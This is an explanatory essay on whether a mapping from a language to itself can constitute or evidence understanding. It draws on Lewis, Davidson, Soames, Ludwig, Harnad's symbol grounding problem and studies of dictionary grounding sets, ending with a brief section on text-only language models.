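# Can a mapping from a language to itself amount to understanding it? Fluent use as evidence, and its limits

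## The question, and what counts as understanding a language

To understand a language is, roughly, to grasp what its words and sentences mean. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about what this grasp consists in, and about how to tell whether another person or a machine has it. A person who understands English can respond to an English sentence with another, but so can several things that seem to understand nothing. Part of the disagreement is about this ability to turn English into English. Is it ever the same thing as understanding English? If not, how good a sign of understanding is it?

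A toy parrot with a recorder inside, an electronic dictionary and a woman in her kitchen are each asked "What is a kettle?" The parrot plays the question back. The dictionary displays "a vessel for boiling water". The woman says "It's that thing on the stove, the one with the spout." All three received English and returned English. Hardly anyone would say the toy understood the question, and most people would deny that the dictionary did, although its answer is accurate and a better definition than the woman's. Saying what she has and the dictionary lacks is harder than it looks. If she had recited the dictionary's definition instead, her words would not have shown that she could recognize a kettle.

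### Functions from a language to itself

Let *E* be the set of all strings of English, from single words to whole books. A function *f* from *E* to *E* assigns exactly one English string *f*(*s*) to each English string *s*. A self-mapping is any function of this kind, for English or another language. The definition does not mention meaning, so very different functions satisfy it, and arguments about understanding depend on which function they concern.

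The simplest mapping from a language to itself is the identity map, *f*(*s*) = *s*, which the toy parrot computes. It preserves meaning perfectly because it returns the same sentence, so it can even be described as a translation of English into English. Philosophers call translating each sentence by itself homophonic translation. It requires only copying, which a photocopier can do.

A paraphrase map changes the wording of a sentence and is meant to keep its meaning. A definition paraphrases a single word. Replacing "kettle" with its dictionary definition turns "What is a kettle?" into "What is a vessel for boiling water?" The two questions are close in meaning but not identical, because a saucepan also fits the definition.

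A permutation of the vocabulary works differently. It assigns to every word *w* a word π(*w*), never giving two words the same partner and leaving no word out, and it carries over to sentences word by word:

*f*(*w*₁ *w*₂ … *w*ₙ) = π(*w*₁) π(*w*₂) … π(*w*ₙ).

If π swaps "kettle" with "ladder" and leaves all other words alone, "What is a kettle?" becomes "What is a ladder?" The new question is still grammatical but means something different. The swap destroys no information, because applying it again restores the original question, as with a simple cipher.

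The last map is the conversational one, from a remark to a fitting reply, and it is the one that matters for chatbots. It is not translation in the strict sense, because a reply need not preserve the meaning of the remark. Usually it shouldn't, since paraphrasing a question does not answer it. An argument about translation therefore does not automatically apply to conversation.

Conversation also fits the definition of a function less well. "Yes, on Tuesday" suits some exchanges and not others, so the input has to be the whole conversation so far, not just the latest remark. Many replies would do equally well, so the function must either return one of them or assign each a probability, with the reply then drawn at random. The woman's answer also depended on where the kettle stood, which was not in any string. Had the kettle been on the table, the same question after the same conversation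 would have called for different words. A self-mapping has no access to the kettle's location unless the input describes it.

### Being understanding and being a sign of it

Two questions about mappings from a language to itself are easily confused. The first is whether having the right mapping would constitute understanding the language, with nothing more required. The second is whether displaying that mapping is evidence of understanding. Fluent conversation could be an excellent sign of understanding without being what understanding is, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection but is not the infection itself.

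*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, observes that researchers who report a machine's test scores often leave it unclear whether they take performance to constitute understanding or to be indirect evidence of it. In the review's example, two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and gets only 76% right on the same test because the formula ignores air resistance. Scientists who agree on these scores can still disagree about which system understands falling objects better. A scientist who holds that performance constitutes understanding will choose LOOK-UP, while a colleague who treats it as indirect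 evidence of what goes on inside the system can choose EQUATION, because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

However, we can prefer EQUATION on the basis of outputs alone. For a time missing from the table, say 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has nothing to return. Chen and colleagues call a view "ability-based" if it defines understanding by what a system can do, and "model-based" if it defines understanding by internal representations or procedures. On either view, a test score is normally only evidence of understanding. Even if understanding is an ability, that ability extends beyond the cases on the test, so we have to infer it from a sample.

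A function specifies which output goes with which input, but doesn't specify how the output is produced. A child who counts on her fingers and a child who has memorised the sums compute the same function over the sums they both know. Whether a self-mapping could constitute understanding therefore depends on whether it matters how the replies are produced, if the replies are the same. The evidential question has a further complication, because even a long conversation shows only a finite sample of the function's inputs and outputs. Anyone who concludes from a conversation that the other party understands English has inferred a general ability from that sample, and understanding from the general ability, and either inference can be wrong.

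Both steps depend on background knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that a high mark in the bar exam is evidence of legal understanding because, in human candidates, the mark plausibly correlates with relevant knowledge, experience and abilities. That correlation may not hold for a very different kind of candidate.

In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes two attitudes that let an answer about what understanding is stand in for an answer about how to test for it, or the reverse. The first, "axiomatic rejection", holds that language models cannot understand, whatever they do, because they lack some necessary condition. Any comprehension test a model passes must then be a bad test, including tests that psychologists readily use on people. The second, the "duck test", holds that whatever behaves as if it understands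 probably does. Its supporters have to say how many tests are enough and why those tests measure understanding rather than something simpler. Trott sides, with reservations, with the duck test, mainly because he wants claims about understanding to be open to disproof. That is a good reason to want behavioural tests, but it does not settle whether passing them is all that understanding amounts to.

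### Words and what they are about

Much of the debate uses a distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax, in the broad sense used here, covers the forms of expressions and the relations among them. Anyone who speaks English can turn "The plim is on the dorf" into "Is the plim on the dorf?" without knowing what a plim or a dorf is. Semantics covers the relations between expressions and what they are about. "Kettle" stands for kettles, a relation philosophers call reference, and "The kettle is on the stove" is true if the kettle is on the stove and false if it is not. The philosopher John Searle based his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, on the claim that computers work on syntax alone and that syntax does not yield semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies this as the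 argument's central claim.

Some facts are hard to classify. "Kettle" and "vessel for boiling water" go together, and a machine could store this as a relation between two expressions. Yet they go together because of what both are about. One of the main points in dispute is how much of semantics one can recover from such relations.

The Italian philosopher Diego Marconi drew a more practical distinction for individual speakers in his book *Lexical Competence* (1997). Inferential competence is the ability to connect words with other words, such as by defining "kettle", supplying a synonym, or concluding from "she bought a kettle" that she bought something. Referential competence is the ability to connect words with things. A speaker uses it to name what she sees, as when she sees a horse and says "horse", and to apply a word she hears, as when she looks into the drawer to answer "Are there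 any spoons in the drawer?" The horse and spoon examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, which Marconi wrote with Luca Gasparri. The entry also shows that a speaker can be stronger in one ability than in the other. A zoologist usually knows far more than a layman about what follows from something's being a manatee, but a layman who has spent her life among manatees may be better than a bookish scientist at recognizing one.

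According to Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Lexical Competence*, one attraction of distinguishing inferential from referential competence is that it replaces a rather mysterious relation between words and the world with something observable, namely what people do with words and objects. Philosophers of artificial intelligence have adopted the distinction for a similar reason. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, drop the word "understanding" because people disagree about both its definition and the capacities it covers, and ask about the two kinds of competence instead. They count paraphrase, deduction and even translation between languages as inferential, and following the command "bring me the hammer" as referential.

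A self-mapping can return only strings, so it can display inferential competence directly and at length. It cannot display referential competence directly, as a person can by fetching a hammer when asked. It may produce a sentence about hammers that only someone who knew hammers would be likely to produce, but an observer would still have to infer the referential competence, and could be wrong.

A text-only system might lack grounding, which is a connection between words and things that does not run only through other words. Suppose a learner who has never seen a kettle looks the word up and finds "vessel", then looks up "vessel" and finds "container", and so on. At some point, it would help to show her a kettle. But showing may not be the only way to ground a word. People can talk about Napoleon even though nobody alive has met him. On one widely held account, they can do so because a chain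 of speakers connects them to him. Writers who demand grounding therefore don't all demand the same thing. Some require perception and action, while others require the right sort of causal history. Chen and colleagues note that the term is sometimes stretched to cover links between one set of symbols and another, which would make it useless for the present purpose.

### Degrees of understanding, and experience

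Understanding a language can be partial. A tourist who can order coffee in Greek but cannot follow the news understands some Greek. Trott suggests that understanding may also come in several kinds, so that a system could have some of its properties and lack others. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) object to critics who infer from a model's failure at some task that it lacks the capacity entirely. By that standard, they argue, any marked difference from human performance would prove a total lack, although people differ among themselves in the same capacities. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that every shortfall is one of degree. Accounts also differ on what "more" understanding means, which could be a wider range of successful behaviour, more basic principles inside the system, or closer contact with the things in question. The question is useful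 when it specifies the system and which part of the language it is supposed to understand.

Understanding a language also seems to differ from having conscious experience. A dog presumably feels things but cannot follow a sentence about last Thursday. Discussions of machines tend to shift from one topic to the other, and Trott wrote his essay after one such episode. In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said that its conversational system LaMDA was sentient. Trott insists that a workable concept of language understanding cannot require sentience.

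Not everybody would accept that. Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but he later restated its conclusion in terms of consciousness and tied the two closely together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects the tie can hold that running a program might produce understanding without consciousness. The tie seems stronger for some words than for others. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what "love" is. The mother means that the girl has not yet experienced it. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, experience might be only how people come to understand the word, not what their understanding consists in. For "kettle" or "Tuesday", it is much less clear that any particular feeling is necessary. In any case, the feeling of having understood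 is a poor guide, since people can feel they have followed a lecture and then find they cannot explain it.

### How a language model produces text

The most capable self-mappings so far are language models, neural networks that compute which piece of text is likely to come next. A model first breaks its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; in an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of calculation that adjust each one based on the others, so that the vector for "bat" changes if "baseball" occurred earlier. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, building a reply one token at a time. During training, developers run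 the model over enormous quantities of text and gradually alter the numbers that govern the calculation, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then train it further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer and write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Many current models also handle images and sound, so "text in, text out" no longer fully describes them.

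The fluency of late-2026 language models is not in dispute. Millière and Buckner already wrote in early 2024 that such models almost never produce a sentence that is hard to understand. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) starts from the systems' "remarkable simulacrum of human language" and asks whether they understand their inputs and outputs. People who disagree about whether the models understand English can therefore agree that they have behavioural competence, the ability to produce fluent replies that suit the context, however the replies come about. Someone who denies that the models understand English has to say what else understanding requires.

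## Why knowing a translation is not knowing a meaning

Understanding a language plausibly requires knowing what its sentences mean. A good translation preserves meaning, but a person can know the correct translation of every sentence in a language without knowing what any of those sentences means.

A translation manual pairs each sentence of one language with a sentence that means the same in another. Suppose a woman who knows neither Hungarian nor Finnish learns from a reliable manual that "A kutya alszik" translates as "Koira nukkuu". She now knows a fact about the two languages and could use it to mark a translation exercise. But she doesn't know that both sentences mean that the dog is sleeping. Memorizing the rest of the manual would give her more pairs of the same kind. She might use them to infer what the sentences mean, as a codebreaker would, but no entry in the manual states this.

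A Finn who reads the same entry in the manual does learn what the Hungarian sentence means, because he already understands the Finnish sentence paired with it. Both readers have the same pairing, so it can't explain why only the Finn understands the Hungarian.

Both halves of an entry could also be Hungarian. "Az eb alszik" means the same as "A kutya alszik", that the dog is sleeping, but uses a rarer word for "dog". The woman could learn that one sentence translates the other and still not know what either means. The entry would at least help a learner who knew the common word and not the rare one. The identity map pairs "A kutya alszik" with itself. A manual made up of such entries would never be wrong, but it couldn't help anyone, because to learn from an entry a reader would have to understand the sentence on the right without understanding the same sentence on the left.

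Homophonic translation is less trivial when two people are involved. If a New Yorker compliments a Londoner on his pants, he should translate her word as "trousers", not "pants". The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that we normally take our neighbours' words to mean what ours do, and make exceptions when the result would be absurd. So homophonic translation between two speakers is a hypothesis that can be false. Even when it is true, the Londoner understands a sentence of hers only if he would understand the same sentence if he said it himself.

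### Lewis's objection to Markerese

In the 1960s the philosopher Jerrold Katz and his colleagues proposed that linguists describe a sentence's meaning with an arrangement of "semantic markers", such as (Human), (Adult) and (Male). Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, objected that these markers are themselves symbols in an artificial language, which he nicknamed Semantic Markerese, so the theory only tells a linguist how to translate English into Markerese. Lewis argued that a person could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true, which he regarded as the first thing to know about its meaning. He added that translation into Latin might serve as well, except that the designers of Markerese could make it unambiguous and give it a more logical grammar.

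Lewis saw that the method was attractive because it uses only symbols and rules for combining them, so it needs no mysterious objects called meanings. But for the same reason it leaves out the relations between symbols and things that aren't symbols, and Lewis held that semantics is about these relations.

Lewis's own proposal also uses functions. The input is a package of circumstances, including a possible state of the world, a time, a place, a speaker and an audience. The output is a truth value. For "Today is Tuesday", the function returns "true" whenever the time in the package falls on a Tuesday. Such a function does not map English to itself, because neither its inputs nor its outputs are English sentences. Lewis did not claim that it captures the whole of a sentence's meaning. "Every dog is a dog" and "Either it is raining or it isn't" are true in all circumstances, so they have the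 same function, but they differ in meaning.

Katz's defenders reply that Lewis misunderstood what the markers were for. Katz wanted to explain why two expressions are synonymous, why a sentence is ambiguous, or why one sentence follows from another. *Common Sense in Semantics* (Katz 1982) breaks the meaning of "chase" into components that include physical movement, speed, a direction towards the thing chased and the purpose of catching it. The components of "follow" are part of this structure, which is why "The police chased the demonstrators" entails "The police followed the demonstrators".

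In *On Markerese*, Pitt replies to Lewis that a representation in Markerese was never supposed to interpret an English sentence, any more than a formula of logic is. Such notations are meant to make structure explicit, and they need interpreting themselves. Katz's markers represent senses, which he took to be abstract objects independent of any mind or language. *Atomism and Semantics* quotes a 1964 passage in which Katz and Jerry Fodor already insisted that a marker such as (Human) is a theoretical construct, like an atom or a gene, and not an English word. Pitt therefore regards Lewis's demand for truth conditions as only a preference about what to call semantics.

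This is a good defence of Katz's theory, but anyone who makes it has to concede the point about understanding. Someone could work out from the markers that whoever chases also follows without knowing what following is. Katz describes an even simpler notation, in which each sense gets a number. "Creature with a heart" might receive 17 and "creature with a kidney" 27. Two expressions with the same number are synonymous, and an expression with two numbers is ambiguous, but nobody could learn from the numbers what a heart is. Katz rejected this notation for a different reason, which was that a bare number has no parts and so cannot show that the sense of "chase" contains the sense of "follow". In any case, by 1982 he no longer thought that semantics described what speakers know. He compared it to the study of numbers, which differs from the study of people's knowledge of numbers.

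### Stating a condition on the world

Lewis's demand for truth conditions suggests a different kind of statement about a foreign sentence. Compare:

- "A hó fehér" translates "Snow is white".
- "A hó fehér" is true if and only if snow is white.

The statement that "A hó fehér" translates as "Snow is white" is about two sentences, and it mentions the English one without using it to talk about snow. The statement that "A hó fehér" is true if and only if snow is white uses the English words to give the condition the world must meet for the Hungarian sentence to be true. Someone who knows this condition knows something about when Hungarians would be right to say "A hó fehér". She could not learn that from the translation alone unless she understood English.

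The difference remains when both sentences belong to English. The homophonic truth-sentence "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" states a fact about English that could have been otherwise, although it looks as empty as the identity map. If English speakers had always used "white" for the colour green, "Snow is white" would have been false, because snow would still have been white, not green. The sentence would still have translated itself, since a homophonic translation holds whatever the words mean.

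The logician Alfred Tarski required a definition of truth for a language to imply a truth-sentence for each sentence of that language. The right-hand side of each truth-sentence had to translate the original sentence, so Tarski took translation for granted in order to define truth. Later, in the 1960s, Donald Davidson made truth-sentences the basis of an influential approach to meaning. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe his project as the reverse of Tarski's, since Davidson took truth for granted and hoped to derive the meanings of sentences from it.

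No list could cover the unlimited number of sentences in a language, so the truth-sentences have to follow from a finite set of axioms about words and ways of combining them. Ludwig (2017), in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, illustrates this with a small fragment of French. One axiom is that "Claudine" refers to Claudine. Another is that a name followed by "dort" makes a true sentence if and only if what the name refers to is sleeping. It follows that "Claudine dort" is true if and only if Claudine is sleeping. With an axiom for "et" ("and"), the same steps give the truth conditions of "Claudine dort et Robert dort" and of longer sentences without limit.

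A person can know that a truth-sentence is true without knowing what it states. Here is one in Hungarian: "'A hó fehér' akkor és csak akkor igaz, ha a hó fehér." An English speaker who learns that the words in the middle mean "is true if and only if" can see from the pattern that the sentence is true. He can make others like it from any Hungarian sentence and still not know that this one has anything to do with snow. Ludwig makes the same point more generally, that knowing a sentence is true does not give a person knowledge of its language.

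A mapping from English to itself can even produce truth-sentences. It puts an English sentence in quotation marks, adds "is true if and only if", and repeats the sentence. Like the identity map, this requires only copying. Any advantage truth-sentences have over translations is available only to people who know what the truth-sentences state.

### What a person would have to know about truth

Knowing what truth-sentences state may not be enough either. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is correct that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Katz objected that if correct truth-sentences were all there was to meaning, English would have only two meanings, one for all true sentences and another for all false ones.

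Soames (1992), in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding*, explains how Davidson hoped to avoid such results. A theory has to derive its truth-sentences from axioms about words. To derive the one about grass, it would apparently need an axiom that "snow" refers to grass and another that "white" applies to green things. But the theory would then wrongly imply that "Snow is grass" is true, which would refute it.

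J. A. Foster showed in 1976 that this requirement is too weak. In a simple language without expressions such as "believes that", we can replace an axiom with another that picks out the same things. Suppose, to use a standard example, that every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. A theory on which "has a heart" applies to creatures with kidneys would never imply a false truth-sentence, but it would still be wrong about what "has a heart" means.

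Suppose we now allow only theories whose truth-sentences have proper translations on the right. Soames, developing another of Foster's arguments, imagines that Maria knows everything in such a theory for part of Italian. She knows that "Firenze è una bella città" is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. But she thinks the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city *and arithmetic is incomplete*. Logicians have proved that arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind yields all its truths. The added clause therefore never changes whether the sentence is true, and Maria's mistake about its meaning is compatible with all her correct beliefs about truth. If she makes a similar mistake about every other sentence, she does not understand Italian. In a variation, she is merely unsure which of the two meanings is right, and Soames concludes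 that she still does not understand the language.

Maria doesn't know that the English sentence on the right translates the Italian one on the left. Davidson accepted that a person who uses a truth theory to interpret a language must know something of this sort about the theory. Soames replies that the notion of truth then contributes almost nothing. If "true" is replaced with "false" throughout, the theory implies "'Firenze è una bella città' is false if and only if Florence is a beautiful city". This is absurd as an account of Italian, but if Maria knows that the sentence on the right translates the one on the left, she can still conclude that the Italian sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city. Soames infers that an explicit theory of translation could replace the truth theory. Ludwig attributes to a 2008 paper by Soames the blunter objection that truth theories provide no more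 than a translation manual does.

Ludwig's answer starts from what he calls the knowledge requirement. An adequate theory of a language must put anyone who knows what it states in a position to understand any sentence of the language from its words and how they combine. A translation manual fails this requirement because a person can know what it states without understanding either language. Ludwig adds that even a manual built from systematic rules need not reveal how a sentence's meaning depends on its parts.

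Ludwig's own candidate is a body of knowledge about a truth theory, not the truth theory itself. In the French example, a person has to know the axioms, what each of them states, and the rules for deriving truth-sentences from them. She must also know that each axiom gives the reference or truth conditions of a French expression by using an English one that translates it. The derivation rules deal with a further difficulty that Soames raised. A theory that implies that "Claudine dort" is true if and only if Claudine is sleeping also implies that it is true if and only if Claudine is sleeping and every dog is a dog. Ludwig counts only truth-sentences whose proofs bring in nothing beyond the axioms for the words in the sentence. From such a truth-sentence, she may conclude that "Claudine dort" means that Claudine is sleeping.

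This does separate Ludwig's theory from a translation manual. To know what the axiom for "dort" states, a person must have the idea of sleeping, whereas the woman with the Hungarian-Finnish manual needed no idea of dogs. But Soames is right that the axiom explains "dort" only to someone who already understands "is sleeping", and Ludwig largely concedes this. Even the explicit statement "'Claudine dort' means that Claudine is sleeping" helps only people who understand the words after "that".

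Naming the meaning itself, instead of another sentence that has it, does not remove this dependence. Ludwig imagines giving the name "Bob" to the proposition that a sentence expresses. Someone could then know that "Claudine dort" means Bob and still have no idea what the French sentence means. Lepore and Ludwig (2006), in *Ontology in the Theory of Meaning*, had already built a small theory of this kind, in which "Brutus" names the meaning of "is ambitious". The theory implies that "Caesar is ambitious" means the value of Brutus for Caesar as argument, in the way that 9 is the value of squaring for 3. It assigns every expression the right meaning but does not explain what any expression means. According to Lepore and Ludwig, we understand a new expression through such a theory only when it matches the expression with one we already understand.

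### Modest and full-blooded theories

In *What Is a Theory of Meaning?* (1975), Michael Dummett asked how much a theory of meaning may take for granted. What he called a modest theory interprets a language for someone who already has the concepts its words express. A full-blooded theory also explains what it is to have those concepts. The axiom for "dort" is modest because it is useful only to someone who already has the concept of sleeping. A full-blooded theory would have to describe what having that concept involves, which might include being able to tell a sleeping dog from a dead one and knowing that a sleeper can be woken.

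Dummett thought that a philosophical account of meaning should be full-blooded, and that a modest one achieves little more than a translation manual. John McDowell later defended modest theories. He doubted that a description of how people speak could capture what they are saying without using the concepts their speech expresses.

The kind of theory we need depends on what we want to explain. A linguist who wants to know how French sentences get their meanings from French words can reasonably assume an understanding of English. But someone who wants to know whether a mapping could amount to understanding a language cannot assume that whoever has the mapping already understands one. For that purpose, a modest theory leaves out what needs explaining.

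Ludwig and Soames both think the explanation must come from elsewhere. Davidson had hoped to find it in the evidence that would confirm a truth theory, starting from how a speaker behaves in her surroundings. Ludwig doubts that behaviour alone is enough, and would relate words to the purposes for which people jointly use them. Soames points out that people often know what a sentence means because they understand it. If so, their knowledge of its meaning cannot explain their understanding.

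### Translation into a language of thought

Understanding English may still consist in translating it, if the translation is into an inner system of representation in which we think. Fodor argued for such a system in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On this view, a child learns the word "dog" by connecting it with an inner symbol that she already has or can build from others. The woman with the Hungarian-Finnish manual lacks a translation into the symbols she thinks with, because neither column contains them. The Finn can connect the Finnish column with his inner symbols, and through it the Hungarian column too.

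This explains why translation helps one reader and not the other, but it assumes that the readers already understand the inner language. Lewis noticed that translation into Markerese could pass for semantics only by relying on our "tacit competence" as speakers of Markerese. Soames argues the same way about truth theories represented in a speaker's head. Such a theory could help explain her understanding of English only if she already understood the system of representation. But then she would not need the theory, because any mechanical pairing of English sentences with their inner counterparts would be enough.

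If she understands the inner language by translating it into a third, we then have to explain how she understands the third, and so on. Some philosophers stop this regress by holding that a thinker uses inner symbols without having to interpret them. If so, people understand at least one language without translating it into another, and we can ask why they could not understand English in the same way.

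## Learning a language from its own dictionary

An English dictionary maps English to itself one word at a time. Like the manual with Hungarian on both sides, it helps a reader who understands one half of an entry but not the other. But a dictionary also defines the words it uses in its definitions, so it might seem that a patient reader could learn the whole language from the book alone.

### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

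In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) argues that a person could not learn a language from its own dictionary alone. He asks us to imagine trying to learn Chinese with only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. We would look up one string of characters and find others, look those up and find more, and never learn what any of them means. He compares this to riding a merry-go-round.

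For someone who already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient languages. They count how often each sign occurs and guess what an ancient kingdom or an enemy government would be likely to write about. If a reader of the Chinese dictionary found twelve entries that referred to one another in a ring, she might guess that they were the months, but only because she already knows about months and has words for them.

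Harnad then imagines a learner who has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary alone. She might notice the ring of twelve, but she would have nothing to compare it with. Harnad thinks she could never succeed. He adds that giving her all of Chinese literature would not help, because it would only supply more symbols.

The codebreaker knows another language and has experience of the world, and the first-language learner has neither. Harnad's argument holds only if the learner fails for lack of experience rather than for lack of another language. That is plausible, since an adult who had grown up without language would still have seen the moon wax and wane about twelve times between one spring and the next, and could match the ring against that. But the thought experiment removes both at once, so it cannot by itself show that the lack of experience is the cause.

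Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret it. He called this the symbol grounding problem. A printed dictionary doesn't need a solution, because its readers supply the understanding. Harnad was criticizing the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to their shapes, as a computer does. Defenders such as Fodor replied that inner symbols get their meaning from the right kind of connection to the world. Harnad answered that explaining this connection is nearly the whole task of explaining how the mind works.

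### Recognizing a zebra from its definition

Harnad's own proposal tries to explain how people can tell two horses apart, judge how alike they are, and call all horses "horse". To compare horses, he suggests, people use iconic representations, internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. Naming also requires categorical representations, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever a learner might confuse with them. Harnad thought a neural network could learn such features from examples and corrections.

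On this account, a child who says "horse" whenever she sees one has only attached a label to a kind of thing. The label becomes a meaningful word when she can combine it with others to describe the world. If she has also learned to recognize stripes, and someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify a zebra the first time she sees one. Harnad took the example from a Chinese dictionary, which defines the word for "zebra" as "striped horse".

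In Marconi's terms, the child already had referential competence with "horse" and "stripes", and the definition extended it to "zebra". Harnad says that "zebra" inherits its grounding from the words that define it. He claims that people must learn some words by looking, though not necessarily "horse", and that definitions can then supply the rest, with the help of logical words such as "not" and "and".

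### Circles of definitions

In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne, Harnad and colleagues (2008) used mathematics to ask how many words a learner would need to know before a dictionary could teach her all the others. They treat the dictionary as a directed graph, in which each word is a point and an arrow runs from word *u* to word *v* if *u* occurs in the definition of *v*.

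Here is a dictionary of six words. The last column leaves out small grammatical words such as "a", "for" and "or".

| Word | Definition | Defining words |
|---|---|---|
| water | a liquid | liquid |
| liquid | water, or something like it | water |
| vessel | a container for liquid | container, liquid |
| container | a vessel | vessel |
| kettle | a vessel for water | vessel, water |
| kettleful | the water in a kettle | water, kettle |

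Let *U* be the set of words a reader already knows. Suppose she can learn a new word only when she knows every defining word in its entry. After one pass through the dictionary, she knows

*R*(*U*) = *U* ∪ {*v* : every defining word of *v* is in *U*}.

She then goes through the dictionary again with her larger vocabulary, and keeps going until a pass adds no new words. The words she ends up with are the reachable set of *U*. If they include every word in the dictionary, *U* is a grounding set.

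A reader who starts with "water" learns "liquid" on the first pass and then gets stuck, because the definitions of "vessel" and "container" each use the other word. If she starts with "water" and "container", she learns "liquid" on the first pass, "vessel" on the second, "kettle" on the third and "kettleful" on the fourth. So "water" and "container" form a grounding set.

No single word is enough, because the dictionary contains two separate circles. "Water" and "liquid" define each other, and "vessel" and "container" depend on each other. The reader has to know one word from each circle, so there are four minimal (smallest possible) grounding sets. Each pairs "water" or "liquid" with "vessel" or "container". If she knew "vessel" and "container" but not "water" or "liquid", she could learn nothing new from the dictionary.

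Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that, in every dictionary, a set of words is a grounding set if and only if it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. If the reader knows no word in some circle, she can never learn any of them, because the definition of the first one she learned would contain a word from the circle that she had to know already. If she knows a word in every circle, she can learn all the remaining words, because as long as any are unknown, at least one of them has a definition free of unknown words. Otherwise, she could step from each unknown word to an unknown word in its definition, and in a finite dictionary she would eventually return to a word she had already visited. Those steps would form a circle of unknown words, which is impossible because she knows a word in every circle.

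### The words that real dictionaries rest on

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues applied this method to four English dictionaries. They first removed every word that no definition uses, then every word used only in the definitions of removed words, and so on until they could remove no more. The words that remain are called the kernel. In the six-word dictionary, "kettleful" would go first and then "kettle", leaving a kernel of four words. A kernel is always a grounding set, though usually not a minimal one.

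The kernel has a further structure. "Water" and "liquid" depend on no word outside their own circle, so they form the core. "Vessel" and "container" are satellites, because the definition of "vessel" also needs "liquid". The core of a real dictionary consists almost entirely of one enormous tangle, in which a reader can get from any word to any other by following definitions. These are the sizes that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found:

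| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Core | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 1,396 |

Finding a minimal grounding set is easy for six words but extremely laborious for thousands. The figures for WordNet and Merriam-Webster come from the smallest sets found in several days of computing, and slightly smaller sets may exist. Even so, about 1.5 per cent of the words or fewer are enough in every case. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English, and their publishers say that they write all definitions with a basic vocabulary of 2,000 words. The researchers found that the definitions often use words outside that vocabulary, and that less than a quarter as many words would have been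 enough.

A dictionary has only one kernel but a vast number of minimal grounding sets, so no single set is the foundation of English. The proportion of words needed for grounding also depends on the size of the dictionary. In an online game, players defined a word, then the words in their definition, and so on until they had defined every word they used. The resulting dictionaries averaged 182 words, of which about 33, or 18 per cent, were needed to ground the rest.

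Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compared the parts of each dictionary using published data on how common words are, how concrete people judge them to be, and at what age people think they learned them. Core words are the most common and the earliest learned, followed by satellites and then by words outside the kernel. This fits the idea that people learn a basic vocabulary first and build on it. But the differences are modest, and people tend to learn common words early anyway. When the researchers controlled for frequency, the differences in age and concreteness shrank considerably.

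The results for concreteness fit Harnad's theory less well. If the basic words got their meaning from the senses, we would expect them to be unusually concrete. The satellites are more concrete than the other words, but the core is about as concrete as the words outside the kernel. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) had already reported that the words in the kernel as a whole were more concrete than the rest, but more abstract once the analysis allowed for the age at which people learn them. Perhaps this is not surprising, since the method selects words for their position among the definitions, which need not reflect how anyone learned them.

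The analysis also uses only the first meaning listed for each word and ignores grammar, so it treats "a dog that chases cats" and "a cat that chases dogs" as the same definition. A reader who knew only the 373 Cambridge words, and no grammar, could not use the dictionary.

Even with these reservations, the numbers are evidence that people can learn most of a vocabulary from definitions. Definitions can also explain things that no one could observe. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues invent the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone turns their senses or an instrument on it, and this description is easy to understand. The researchers expect people to combine experience and explanation throughout their lives. They do not think that children learn one minimal grounding set by experience and everything else from definitions. But they insist that the first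 words have to come from experience, because a learner with no words cannot understand an explanation.

### Why language models do so well

A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as Harnad's first-language learner with all of Chinese literature. In 1990 Harnad proposed using neural networks to link words to sensory input. A text-only model is a neural network, but it gets no sensory input. Millière and Buckner therefore observe that a problem first raised about older systems of explicit symbols and rules comes up again for these models. But if Harnad is right that a learner could never make progress with symbols alone, it is hard to explain why the models answer questions so well.

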